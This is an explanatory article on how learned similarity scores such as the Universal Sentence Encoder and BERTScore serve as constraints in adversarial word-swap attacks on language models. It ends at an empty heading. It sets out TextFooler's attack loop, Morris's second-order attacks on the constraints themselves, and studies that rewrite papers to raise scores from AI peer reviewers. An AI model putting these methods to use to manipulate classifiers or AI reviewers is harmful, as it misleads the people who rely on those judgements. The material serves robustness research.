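# Learned text-similarity metrics as constraints in adversarial attacks on language models

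## How similarity scores decide what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, even though the correct answer should stay the same. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect for image classifiers in 2014, and researchers soon looked for it in language. In the standard language example, a classifier labels a film review negative. Someone then swaps three or four words for near-synonyms, and the classifier labels the review positive, though any human reader can still tell that the critic hated the film. Researchers run such attacks to measure how robust a model is and sometimes to produce extra training data.

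The requirement in that definition that the correct answer stay the same is hard to automate, because it means judging whether the new text still means what the original meant. People could do this, but an attack may try hundreds of variants of a single sentence, so many attacks use a second learned model instead. This model compares the two texts and returns a similarity score, and the attack accepts any text whose score reaches a fixed threshold.

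Attacks on images don't need a second model to measure similarity. An image is a grid of numbers, and the attacker can cap the change to each pixel at, say, 8 of 255 brightness levels. With a cap that small, the two pictures look the same to a person. Capping the number of changed words doesn't preserve the meaning of a text in the same way, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a review changes one word, just as replacing it with "fine" does. Counting changed letters has the same problem, since "implicit" and "explicit" differ by only two. Edit counts suit attacks that plant typing errors, but they barely reflect changes in meaning when an attack swaps whole words.

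### The attack loop

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), shows how the parts work together. The attacker can only submit texts to the model under attack, called the victim model, and read its answer and confidence for each one.

1. The program deletes each word of the text in turn, queries the victim model, and notes how far its confidence in the correct label falls. It ranks the words by that fall and drops function words such as "the".
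2. For the top-ranked word it collects up to 50 replacements from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each replacement into the text and computes the similarity score. Replacements that score below the threshold go no further. This test is the constraint.
4. It compares the victim model's answers on the surviving texts. If any of them changes the answer, the program returns the one with the highest similarity and stops.
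5. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the victim's confidence most, moves to the next word on the list and returns to step 2. If the list runs out, the attack has failed.

Written as a formula, with F for the victim model, x for the original text, x′ for the changed one, S for the similarity score and ε for the threshold, success means

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

A text counts as an adversarial example only if it both changes the model's answer and meets the similarity threshold. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the search finds such a text.

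In the 2019 experiments, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews by changing about one word in six. It needed an average of 166 queries per review, whereas trying every combination of 50 replacements for each word in a 20-word review would take 50²⁰ queries. The procedure still worked in 2025, when Lin, Chen and colleagues used it in *Breaking the Reviewer* to raise the scores that GPT-4o and three other large models gave to scientific papers.

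Other attacks have the same structure but use different components. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for building attacks, describes every attack as a goal (here, a changed answer), a way of proposing changes, a search method and a list of constraints. Of the seven attacks in the paper's comparison, three use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a 2018 Google model, as a constraint, and a fourth uses an older kind of sentence vector. The other three use only word-level distances, edit counts or a language model's estimate of fluency.

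### Sentence encoders and the angle between two texts

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar directions, so the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of how far apart two texts are. The usual score is the cosine of that angle:

c = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u and v are the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

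Some attacks use angular similarity instead, which is 1 − arccos(c)/π, where c is the cosine similarity. The two measures express the same information on different scales and are easy to confuse. TextFooler's threshold is an angular similarity of 0.841, which corresponds to an angle of (1 − 0.841) × π, or about 0.50 radians (28.6 degrees), and a cosine of 0.878. Using 0.841 as a cosine threshold would allow an angle of nearly 33 degrees, making the test looser than intended.

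It also matters which two texts the program compares. In their written description, Jin and colleagues compare each candidate with the source text, but in their pseudo-code they compare it with the current text, which may already contain earlier swaps. If a program follows the pseudo-code, the changes can add up. In the worst case, two swaps that each use the full 28.6 degrees leave the final text 57 degrees from the source text, a cosine of 0.54, and three bring the cosine down to 0.07. Real swaps will rarely all move the text in the same direction.

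In the paper's attacks on BERT, the mean USE similarity between original and changed texts was 0.86 on long film reviews and 0.57 on news items. The news average could not be that low if every changed text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.878 with its original. Either the averages are on a different scale, or the check compared something other than the two full texts.

### BERTScore

BERTScore represents each token separately (tokens are the words and word pieces that a language model works on) instead of compressing a whole text into a single vector. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the metric to grade machine translations and image captions against a human-written reference. Older metrics count shared words, so they can miss a paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than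 "consumers prefer imported cars". A constraint built on word overlap would make the same mistake, which explains why attackers later adopted BERTScore.

BERTScore starts by running both texts through a language model, which gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. Each token in one text then takes its closest partner in the other, by cosine. Recall averages the best matches of the original's tokens, precision does the same for the changed text's tokens, and F1 combines the two:

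R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

P = (1/|x′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here |x| is the number of tokens in x. Several tokens may share one partner, and the pairs need not be in order. Users can optionally weight rare words more heavily.

Suppose an attack changes "service was good" to "service was bad". Say the similarity between the two occurrences of "service" is 0.98 and between the two occurrences of "was" is 0.97, slightly below 1 because the context has changed. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors are close together; suppose their similarity is 0.85. Precision, recall and F1 are then all (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.933. A constraint with a threshold of 0.85 would accept the changed text, even though it reverses the review.

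The reversal lowers the similarity score even less in a longer text. With the same swap in a 20-token review whose other 19 tokens match at 0.98, the score rises to about 0.97.

### Regression metrics

The third family consists of regression metrics, which are models trained to predict human quality ratings as a number. Translation researchers have collected large sets of these ratings for machine output. BLEURT, which Google released in 2020, takes a candidate translation and a reference as input. COMET, which the translation company Unbabel released the same year, also takes the untranslated source sentence. MetricX is a later family of regression metrics from Google.

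Inside, a pretrained language model turns the input into vectors and a small final layer, the regression head, turns the vectors into one number. In the simplest design, which *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) sets out, the head works from the vector of a single marker token placed at the front of the input. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

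where yᵢ is the human rating of example i, ŷᵢ is the predicted rating and N is the number of examples.

To use a translation metric as a constraint, an attacker enters the original text as the reference and the changed text as the candidate. The score then roughly estimates how good a translation people would consider the changed text, so it mixes fluency with accuracy, and it may not run from 0 to 1. MetricX predicts an error score, where lower is better, so the constraint must set a maximum score instead of a minimum.

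The loss function may also create a weakness, because it measures average error over the translations in the training set. Fluent sentences with one word's meaning reversed are probably rare there, so bad predictions on them add little to the loss. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues had already objected that metrics trained on human ratings may generalise poorly to new kinds of text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* repeats the warning seven years later.

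### Two ways to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a constraint passes a text whose meaning has changed, such as "Service was bad". A false rejection occurs when it blocks a text whose meaning is intact, as when a strict threshold excludes "consumers prefer imported cars". False acceptances inflate the attack success rate and make the victim model look more fragile than it is, while false rejections hide real weaknesses. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

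The attack loop makes false acceptances a bigger problem than their frequency suggests, because a text whose meaning has changed is also much more likely to change the victim model's answer, and the new answer is then correct. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 candidate texts pass the constraint, and 50 of them are false acceptances. If the victim's answer changes on 60% of those 50 and on 2% of the 950 faithful texts, the attack collects 30 false acceptances and 19 faithful texts. False acceptances are only 5% of the texts that pass the constraint, but they make up about three in five of the resulting "adversarial examples".

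All of this can happen without anyone targeting the constraint, but someone can also target it deliberately. A text built to fool the constraint is a second-order adversarial example, regardless of the victim model's output.

Jin and colleagues list three requirements for a good attack: people should give the altered text the same label as the original, people should judge that the two mean the same, and the altered text should read naturally. Their formula tests only the second, using a similarity score as a proxy, though they did ask human judges about all three. They call any text that satisfies the formula "valid", but a reader wants that word to mean that people agree the meaning or the label is unchanged, which is a stronger condition.

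Whether a change in meaning also changes the correct label depends on the task. Replacing "a delightful comedy" with "a delightful thriller" changes the meaning but not the sentiment label, which may be good enough for an attack on a sentiment classifier. In textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, even a slight change in meaning can change the label. "A man is playing guitar" does not follow from "a person is playing guitar", but it does if "man" is replaced with "person". A similarity score contains no information about the victim model's task, so a single threshold can be too strict for sentiment classification and too loose for entailment.

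### What 0.85 means on BERTScore's scale

A minimum BERTScore of 0.85 may be a very weak constraint despite the high number, depending on the underlying language model and whether the scores are rescaled.

BERTScore can in principle range from −1 to 1, like any cosine similarity, but Zhang and colleagues found a much narrower range in practice. They tentatively attribute this to the geometry that the language models learn, in which the vectors of unrelated tokens already point in broadly similar directions. The matching rule must add to the effect, because it matches each token with its most similar counterpart and ignores the rest. The undated note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, by Zhang, Kishore and Wu, gives the usual range as 0.85 to 0.95 for RoBERTa-large, the default model for English.

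Their remedy is baseline rescaling. They paired up sentences at random from a large web corpus, so that the two halves of a pair had nearly nothing in common, and averaged the scores. That average is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b),

which puts an average random pair at 0 and a perfect match at 1.

The documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023) gives both a raw F1 of 0.9593 and a rescaled F1 of 0.7590 for the same sample files, which implies that b is 0.831 for RoBERTa-large. The figures in the rescaling note imply a slightly higher value, about 0.838. Unrelated English sentences therefore score around 0.83, and a raw threshold of 0.85 is 0.02 above that.

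Some unrelated pairs score above the threshold. On the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts language models, a user asked *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?* and posted the output for "who are you" against "look at the dogs". The F1 score was 0.875, using RoBERTa-large without rescaling.

| RoBERTa-large, F1 | Raw | Rescaled (b = 0.831) |
|---|---|---|
| Average random pair | 0.831 | 0.00 |
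| A raw threshold of 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.11 |
| "who are you" / "look at the dogs" | 0.875 | 0.26 |
| "service was good" / "service was bad" (invented matches) | 0.933 | 0.60 |
| Sample files in the software's documentation | 0.959 | 0.76 |
| A rescaled threshold of 0.85 | 0.975 | 0.85 |

A rough calculation shows how much rewriting the raw threshold of 0.85 allows. If unchanged tokens in a 20-token text match at 0.98 and replaced ones fall to the random level of 0.83, an attack can replace 17 tokens and still score above the threshold. The true limit is lower, because changing that much context would also reduce the scores of the three unchanged tokens, but the threshold still does not guard against heavy rewriting.

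*RECOM* (2026) also found that BERTScore gives mismatched texts high scores. It compared answers to open-ended Reddit questions with reference answers. Properly matched answers scored between 0.853 and 0.866 before rescaling, and randomly mismatched ones scored 0.842. The paper recommends reporting rescaled BERTScore values together with a random baseline.

Rescaling makes similarity scores easier to read, but it is a linear conversion, so it doesn't change how texts rank, and every threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other. If "service was bad" scores higher than an accurate paraphrase before rescaling, it still does afterwards. Rescaling can prevent someone from choosing a threshold of 0.85 just because it looks high.

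BERTScore values also depend on the model used to compute them. TextAttack's BERTScore constraint accepts a text if its F1 is at least a chosen minimum. By default, it uses BERT-base, a smaller model than RoBERTa-large, and does not rescale scores. Each model has its own baseline, so a minimum of 0.85 is not equally strict with both. The BERTScore package documentation therefore recommends that researchers publish a short code recording the model, layer, software version and whether they rescaled.

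A BERTScore constraint can also miss changes in long texts. RoBERTa-large accepts about 510 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest. The fake-news articles in TextFooler's 2019 experiments averaged 885 words, so the constraint would not detect any change in the second half of texts like those.

### Two studies of AI peer reviewers

Conferences have begun testing language models as reviewers of scientific papers, and two recent studies attack such reviewers. Both rely on BERTScore to show that their edits to a paper do not change its scientific content.

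In a June 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues applied five existing attacks to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They counted an attack as successful when the total of eight review scores rose by at least one point. On their main dataset, TextFooler succeeded on 85% to 92% of papers, depending on the model. Part of that rate may be noise, because the search queries the reviewing model about fifty times with randomness switched on and needs a gain of only one point out of a possible 80. They measured similarity after the attacks had run, by computing BERTScore between each altered sentence and its original.

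| Attack | What it changes | Mean BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | words | 0.9885 |
| BERT-Attack | words | 0.9828 |
| DeepWordBug | letters | 0.9816 |
| PuncAttack | punctuation | 0.9749 |
| StyleAdv | whole sentences, into Bible style | 0.8558 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the edits are "subtle and semantically faithful", but their own example of BERT-Attack makes that hard to accept. It changes the claim that a model can help with "implicit relation discovery" to one about "explicit relation discovery", which is a different claim. Their example of PuncAttack inserts an ampersand inside the word "conjunction", which leaves the meaning intact. Yet PuncAttack has the lower average similarity score. The averages cover many sentences and aren't scores for these two examples, but the ranking follows how far the token vectors move, and breaking up a word moves them a good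 deal.

The study's description of BERTScore mentions no rescaling, and another of its results makes rescaling very unlikely. Human reviews of the same paper scored 0.8403 against each other, and human reviews of different papers scored 0.8468. After rescaling, reviews of unrelated papers should score far lower. If these are raw scores, BERTScore did not distinguish reviews of the same paper from reviews of different papers. The 0.8558 for style rewriting is only about 0.01 above the score for reviews of different papers, so it does not show whether the Bible-style sentences kept their meaning. The user study does not show this either, because it asked people to spot attacked papers, which tests how noticeable the edits are.

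If the model was RoBERTa-large, rescaling would turn BERT-Attack's score of 0.9828 into about 0.90 and StyleAdv's 0.8558 into about 0.15. A strict threshold of 0.85 on the rescaled scores would still pass the average BERT-Attack edit but block nearly all style rewriting, whether or not it preserved the meaning.

*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that rewrites only a paper's abstract and checks each rewrite against two constraints. Its BERTScore against the original must be at least 0.85, and, as a test of fluency, it must be nearly as predictable to a small language model as the original. The program discards any rewrite that fails either check and tries again. It sends the others to an AI reviewer and uses the reviewer's score to guide the next attempt. After ten attempts on each of 93 papers,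 the share of papers with a higher review score exceeded the share with a lower one by 46 to 58 percentage points across three AI reviewers.

The paper does not specify the language model behind its BERTScore or the variant, and it does not mention rescaling, so the strictness of the test is unknown. With raw RoBERTa-large scores, a threshold of 0.85 is barely above the level of random sentences. With rescaled scores, it would require a raw score of 0.975. The software also has a separate default for scientific English, with a different baseline. The threshold seems more likely to apply to raw scores, because several of the rewriting strategies add or recast whole sentences, and edits that large would seldom reach 0.975.

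One of the strategies is to have the rewriting model "exaggerate contribution, impact and novelty". An abstract that claims more than the original has a different meaning, even if the experiments behind it are identical, so the attack is doubtful if adversarial examples must preserve meaning. It may still be valid if only the correct label has to stay the same, since inflated claims give a reviewer no good reason to raise the score.

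Chen and colleagues also checked with people, which matters more than the threshold. Twenty-one respondents with postgraduate degrees compared six pairs of abstracts, one for each strategy, and 88.9% of the responses agreed that the core research content was the same. Six pairs are few, and "core content" is a looser standard than meaning. To catch careless respondents, the questionnaire also included a pair in which one abstract reversed a reported result. A BERTScore threshold of 0.85 would not catch that kind of change, because reversing a result can take one or two words in an abstract of perhaps two hundred, and by the arithmetic above the altered version would score close to 0.98.

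## Attacking the constraint directly: the Universal Sentence Encoder against BERTScore

A textual entailment model predicts with 99.8% confidence that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When an attacker changes the first of these to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly predicts, with 99.9% confidence, that the sentences contradict each other. But the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gives the original and changed text a cosine similarity of 0.93, so an attack that relied on USE would count the new prediction as an error.

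In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, Morris (2020) used this example to argue that many apparent errors of victim models may be errors of the constraint, whereas earlier work had attributed all of them to the victim model. Morris coined the term "second-order adversarial example" for a text that fools the constraint, and designed an attack that searches for such texts to compare USE with BERTScore.

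A score of 0.93 would pass the similarity constraints of several published attacks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list cosine thresholds of 0.878 for TextFooler, 0.7 for CLARE and at most 0.7 for BERT-Attack. BAE's threshold is slightly higher, at 0.936, but BAE compares each version of a text with the version before it, so changing "men" and "sitting" one at a time might still pass.

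### A synonym attack and an antonym attack

Morris built two attacks from parts of the TextAttack library. The synonym attack runs a loop like TextFooler's, with USE or BERTScore as the constraint, but takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings. Morris calls a changed text a first-order adversarial example if it fools the classifier and keeps the original meaning.

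The antonym attack leaves the classifier out altogether. It swaps words for their WordNet antonyms and succeeds when

S(x, x′) ≥ ε and at least γ words of x′ differ from x.

As before, S is the similarity score and ε the threshold. In the experiments γ is 3, so the attack has to reverse at least three words while keeping the score high. Few rewrites meet both conditions, so Morris uses beam search, which keeps several promising rewrites at each step instead of only the best one.

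Both attacks also use GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reject any new word whose log-probability in context is lower than the old word's by 2 or more. With natural logarithms, this means the new word can be at most about seven times less likely. Neither attack may change a word twice, change function words or edit the premise of an entailment pair. Both compare every candidate with the original text, so small changes can't add up to a large change in meaning without being detected.

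Morris scores the whole input, whereas TextFooler scores only a window of 15 words around each swap. The window may explain why TextFooler's news items averaged a full-text similarity of 0.57 despite its much higher threshold. The paper does not specify whether the whole input includes the premise in entailment pairs. If it does, the unchanged premise raises every entailment score, including the 0.93 in the opening example.

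Morris counts antonyms as a proxy for a change in meaning, so that people don't have to judge every text. Morris expects that with enough antonyms the meaning has almost certainly changed. That is usually right, though antonyms can cancel out. For example, "this bond rises when rates fall" and "this bond falls when rates rise" describe the same relationship. The three-word minimum is a bigger problem because it excludes every reversal that takes only one or two words, such as "good" to "bad", and those changes move a similarity score least. It would even exclude the opening example, which Morris produced with γ set to 2.

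### The constraint robustness curve

A looser threshold lets both attacks succeed more often. Under a good constraint, the synonym attack succeeds at thresholds that stop the antonym attack. Morris plots this as a constraint robustness curve, with the antonym attack's success rate on the horizontal axis, the synonym attack's on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold. The curve avoids comparing USE and BERTScore at the same threshold, which would be unfair because their scales differ.

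Suppose the synonym attack succeeds on 40% of texts at a threshold of 0.95, on 60% at 0.85 and on 70% at 0.75, while the antonym attack succeeds on 5%, 15% and 30%. With straight lines between the points, starting from zero, the area under the curve is 0.1575. That number means little by itself, because the curve would not reach 100% on either axis even without a constraint. Some sentences don't contain three words with plausible antonyms, and some classifications survive every synonym. Morris therefore divides the area by the product of the two highest success rates:

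ACCS = area / (highest synonym success rate × highest antonym success rate).

ACCS stands for Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, where "C-statistic" is another name for the area under a curve. The invented figures give an ACCS of 0.1575 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.75. Morris's toy case has the same two maxima but an area of 0.105, so its ACCS is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. A straight line from the origin to the end of the curve also has an area of 0.105 under it, so an ACCS of 0.5 means that, on balance, the two attacks approach their maxima at the same pace as the threshold loosens. A higher value means the synonym attack approaches its maximum sooner, and a lower value means the antonym attack does.

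The idea comes from the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positives against its false positives as its threshold changes. A classifier that guesses at random accepts good and bad items at equal rates, so its ROC curve is a diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. For a constraint, Morris sets the minimum area at 0. A useless constraint accepts all the second-order examples at a single threshold, so its curve stays at the bottom of the graph until the far end and has no area beneath it.

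Random scores don't lead to 0.5 here because both attacks search for a rewrite that passes the threshold. The antonym attack needs only one of its many rewrites of a sentence to pass by chance, which would probably happen even at a high threshold. The synonym attack needs a rewrite that passes by chance and also fools the classifier, which is rarer.

A useless constraint does not always score exactly 0, however. If a constraint gave all texts the same score, both attacks' success rates would jump from 0 to their maxima at one threshold, and the curve would have only two points. The area under the curve is 0 if the points are joined by a step that runs along the bottom and then up, but 0.5 if they are joined by a straight line. Morris does not specify which to use.

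### USE ahead in nine comparisons

The experiments used three datasets of English sentences. SNLI consists of entailment pairs, while SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain film-review text with sentiment labels. On each dataset, Morris attacked BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT. He ran each attack on 100 test examples, at thresholds from 0.75 to 1.0 in steps of 0.01. For SST-2, which has some very short texts, he used thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.02.

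| Dataset | Victim model | ACCS, BERTScore | ACCS, USE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.590 | 0.730 | 0.140 |
| SNLI | ALBERT | 0.569 | 0.678 | 0.109 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.575 | 0.721 | 0.146 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.290 | 0.423 | 0.133 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 0.407 | 0.464 | 0.057 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.106 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.382 | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 0.388 | 0.427 | 0.039 |
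| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.448 | 0.466 | 0.018 |

USE has a higher ACCS than BERTScore in every row. According to Morris, it let the synonym attack find more texts and the antonym attack find fewer. The average gap is 0.13 on SNLI and 0.10 on SST-2, but only 0.02 on Rotten Tomatoes, and it almost disappears when BERT is the victim. Morris gives no error bars, but with 100 examples, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so the Rotten Tomatoes results are best read as ties.

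The nine rows are also not independent tests. The antonym attack doesn't use the victim model, so for a given dataset and constraint its results should be the same for BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, apart from chance differences in which examples are picked. If USE resists antonyms better than BERTScore on SNLI, that one advantage will appear in all three SNLI rows.

### The opposite result on paraphrase data

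Morris had reason to expect BERTScore to outperform the Universal Sentence Encoder. Word-swap attacks change only a few words in a sentence, and a token-by-token comparison seems well suited to catching them. In an appendix, Morris tested both metrics on text pairs that already had labels, and BERTScore did better on two of the three datasets.

The measure was the area under an ordinary ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect metric would score 1.

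| Dataset | AUC, BERTScore | AUC, USE | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.764 | 0.827 | USE, by 0.063 |
| PAWS | 0.662 | 0.608 | BERTScore, by 0.054 |
| Adversarial SNLI | 0.710 | 0.635 | BERTScore, by 0.075 |

QQP consists of real questions from Quora, some of them duplicates. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order; it might pair "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York", for example. Morris took 1,000 examples from each. Morris also built Adversarial SNLI to imitate what an attack might propose. It has ten variants of each of 1,000 SNLI sentences, with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words replaced by either synonyms or antonyms.

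The BERTScore figures are close to the 0.761 on QQP and 0.685 on PAWS that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Neither metric does well on PAWS, where an AUC of 0.662 means that a non-paraphrase scores higher than a paraphrase about one time in three. Better performance is possible, since a BERT classifier whose training data included PAWS pairs reached 0.831 in the 2019 experiments.

BERTScore separates the texts better on the two datasets that most resemble the output of an attack, yet has the lower ACCS when attacks are run. Morris found this surprising and proposed that BERTScore is better at measuring changes of one or two words, while USE is better at measuring larger changes. The paper does not test this explanation. The antonym attack always had to swap at least three words, so it gives no results for smaller changes. Adversarial SNLI has five levels of swapping and could have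 partly tested the explanation, but Morris reports only a single AUC for all five together. The explanation fits that dataset fairly well, because half of a five-word sentence is only two or three words, but it fits PAWS less well, because reversing a route moves several words at once.

Other differences between the two tests could also account for the reversal. AUC reflects how a metric scores typical pairs, whereas an attack searches for exceptions. BERTScore might give most antonym sentences a suitably low score but rate one rewrite of each sentence too highly, which would be enough for a beam search to succeed.

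The range of thresholds may also matter. Morris notes that BERTScore values tend to be lower than USE values, so 0.8 on USE might correspond to something like 0.5 on BERTScore. Yet the attacks covered the same numerical range for both. Stopping at 0.75 may leave out many of BERTScore's looser thresholds, which would cut its curve short and change the maxima in the ACCS formula. Morris designed the curve to make differences of scale irrelevant, and using the same cutoff for both scores partly defeats that purpose. It isn't clear which score benefits. The AUC figures don't have this problem because they include every threshold.

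The ACCS results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' description of BERTScore as more robust to challenging examples than existing metrics, although Morris presents them as contradicting it. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore on PAWS with BLEU, METEOR and five other metrics for generated text, the best of which reached 0.650. Their test did not include a sentence encoder, so BERTScore could outperform all seven metrics and still perform worse than USE.

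### Is USE "effective"?

The ACCS figures don't support the sharp contrast in Morris's abstract, which calls USE "effective" as a constraint and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual". With BERT as the victim, USE scores 0.383 on Rotten Tomatoes, while BERTScore scores 0.590 on SNLI. Figures from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but USE is also below 0.5 in five of the six film-review rows. In those five rows, the antonym attack approaches its maximum sooner than the synonym attack does as the threshold loosens.

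Later, Morris is more cautious, and writes that neither score did especially well and leaves the search for a better constraint to future work. The list of contributions in the published workshop version still has the placeholder "[robust—not robust]" where the conclusion should be.

The synonym attack's success rate also has a problem. Morris counted every success as a first-order adversarial example, which by definition keeps the meaning of the original, but did not ask people whether the meaning had survived. The paper's one sentiment example does keep its meaning reasonably well. A reviewer predicts that science-fiction fans will "stomp away in disgust", the attack changes "disgust" to "horror" and "however" to "still", and BERT's prediction switches from negative to positive. The USE similarity is 0.96, and the review is plainly still negative.

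Other swaps were probably worse, because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word and the attack doesn't check which sense the word has in the sentence. In 2022 Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of about 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, another attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, matched the sense of the original word. PWWS has no similarity constraint, so the share of matching swaps was probably higher in Morris's experiments, but he didn't measure it.

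When a swap uses a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, gets past the constraint and changes the classifier's answer, it is a false acceptance, but it still raises ACCS. Part of USE's advantage comes from letting the synonym attack succeed more often, and some of those extra successes may be texts that USE should have blocked. This concern is greatest on SNLI, where USE looks best, because entailment labels are so sensitive to small changes in meaning that a model may well be right to change its answer after a synonym swap.

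Morris takes some reassurance from the synonym attack succeeding more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and infers that most adversarial examples in the literature may be first-order. Morris also supports this with a separate study in which human raters judged that texts from two well-known attacks kept their meaning about 65% of the time. The ratio of the two success rates is poor evidence for the inference. The antonym attack fails whenever a sentence lacks three words with plausible antonyms, however weak the constraint is. It also doesn't measure which texts an ordinary attack proposes or how the victim model responds to them, and the share of false acceptances in an ordinary attack depends on both.

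In another example from the paper, the antonym attack rewrites the same review so that the film "may displease those who hate movies that blare with pop songs", and old fans stomp away instead of young ones. USE gives this text a similarity score of 0.92 despite three reversals, so the constraint has failed. But the classifier still correctly labels the review negative, so an ordinary attack would not have counted the text as a success. A second-order adversarial example inflates the attack success rate only if it also changes the victim model's prediction, and Morris does not report how many did.

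Antonyms are also only one way to change what a sentence means. An attack can swap who did what to whom, drop a "not", or change a name or a number, and Morris tried none of these. A successful antonym attack proves that the constraint allows some changes in meaning, but a low success rate can't establish that USE is robust, because the constraint may still allow changes of other kinds.

### Whether real attacks use antonyms

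Chiang and Lee doubt that the antonym attack resembles attacks on classifiers. Those attacks swap the words that matter most to the classifier, while an attack on a sentence encoder swaps the words that change the sentence's vector least, and the two sets of words can be very different. They also point out that Morris used only antonyms. Their own counts give this objection some support, since antonyms never made up more than 0.34% of the swaps that PWWS, TextFooler and BAE made against four news classifiers. In their own experiment on USE, they therefore changed only words that TextFooler had changed in its attacks.

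This limits how much ACCS can predict about published attacks, but it is a weaker defence of USE than it seems. TextFooler takes its replacements from word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, so it excludes most antonyms before USE scores anything. Attacks that take replacements from a language model, such as BERT-Attack, have no such filter. In Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

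### What later work has tested

Nobody appears to have repeated the antonym attack on newer encoders or computed ACCS for any other similarity score, although Morris asked for more constraints and different attack designs. Chiang and Lee repeated their 2022 swap experiment with four encoders newer than USE but did not run a search against any of them. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that both USE and BERTScore handle antonyms poorly and attributes this to their mainly unsupervised training. The paper agrees with Morris that the holes exist but doesn't settle which score has more of them.

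The closest test of newer encoders uses a fixed set of sentences. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of paraphrases. It converts one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph, for instance by replacing a word with its antonym, and generates a new sentence from it. It keeps the new sentence only if an entailment model is more than 90% confident that the sentence contradicts the original. Two annotators each checked 200 of these sentences and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the dataset. Li and colleagues then measured whether each of 29 encoders placed the original closer to its paraphrase or to the altered sentence.

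Across the encoders, the antonym version scored at least as high as the true paraphrase in 30.96% of cases, the negated version in 29.17%, and the version with swapped roles, such as a tiger biting a snake instead of the reverse, in 20.84%. In these cases, no threshold can accept the paraphrase without also accepting the sentence that contradicts it.

The encoders differed widely. On the harder of the two datasets, in which paraphrases share fewer words, sentence-t5-large did best, scoring 0.80 out of 1 on a combined accuracy measure. The compact model distiluse-base-v2, trained to imitate a multilingual version of USE, scored 0.44. Morris's results for USE are therefore a poor guide to how a newer encoder would do.

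These percentages don't translate directly into attack success rates. The true paraphrases in *Sentence Smith* often reword the whole sentence, which makes the test harder than telling a synonym swap from an antonym swap. But Li and colleagues chose at random which element to alter, whereas a beam search would choose the highest-scoring reversal.

Some recent attacks no longer use a similarity score to decide which rewordings count as successes. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions to make language models give answers that their source documents don't support. In the attacks that generate thousands of candidates, they used a cosine threshold to narrow the search, because checking every candidate with a language model would take too many resources. They counted an attack as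 a success only if a language model judged that the original and reworded questions entail each other.

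## What human judges say about texts that passed the threshold

Morris's ACCS compares one constraint with another, but it doesn't show where to set a threshold or how many of the texts that pass one have kept their meaning. Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of researchers used human judges to study those questions. Their results differ widely, mostly because they asked different questions. By one estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts are valid, while in another study people gave 86% of them the original's label.

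### Two synonym attacks on a five-point scale

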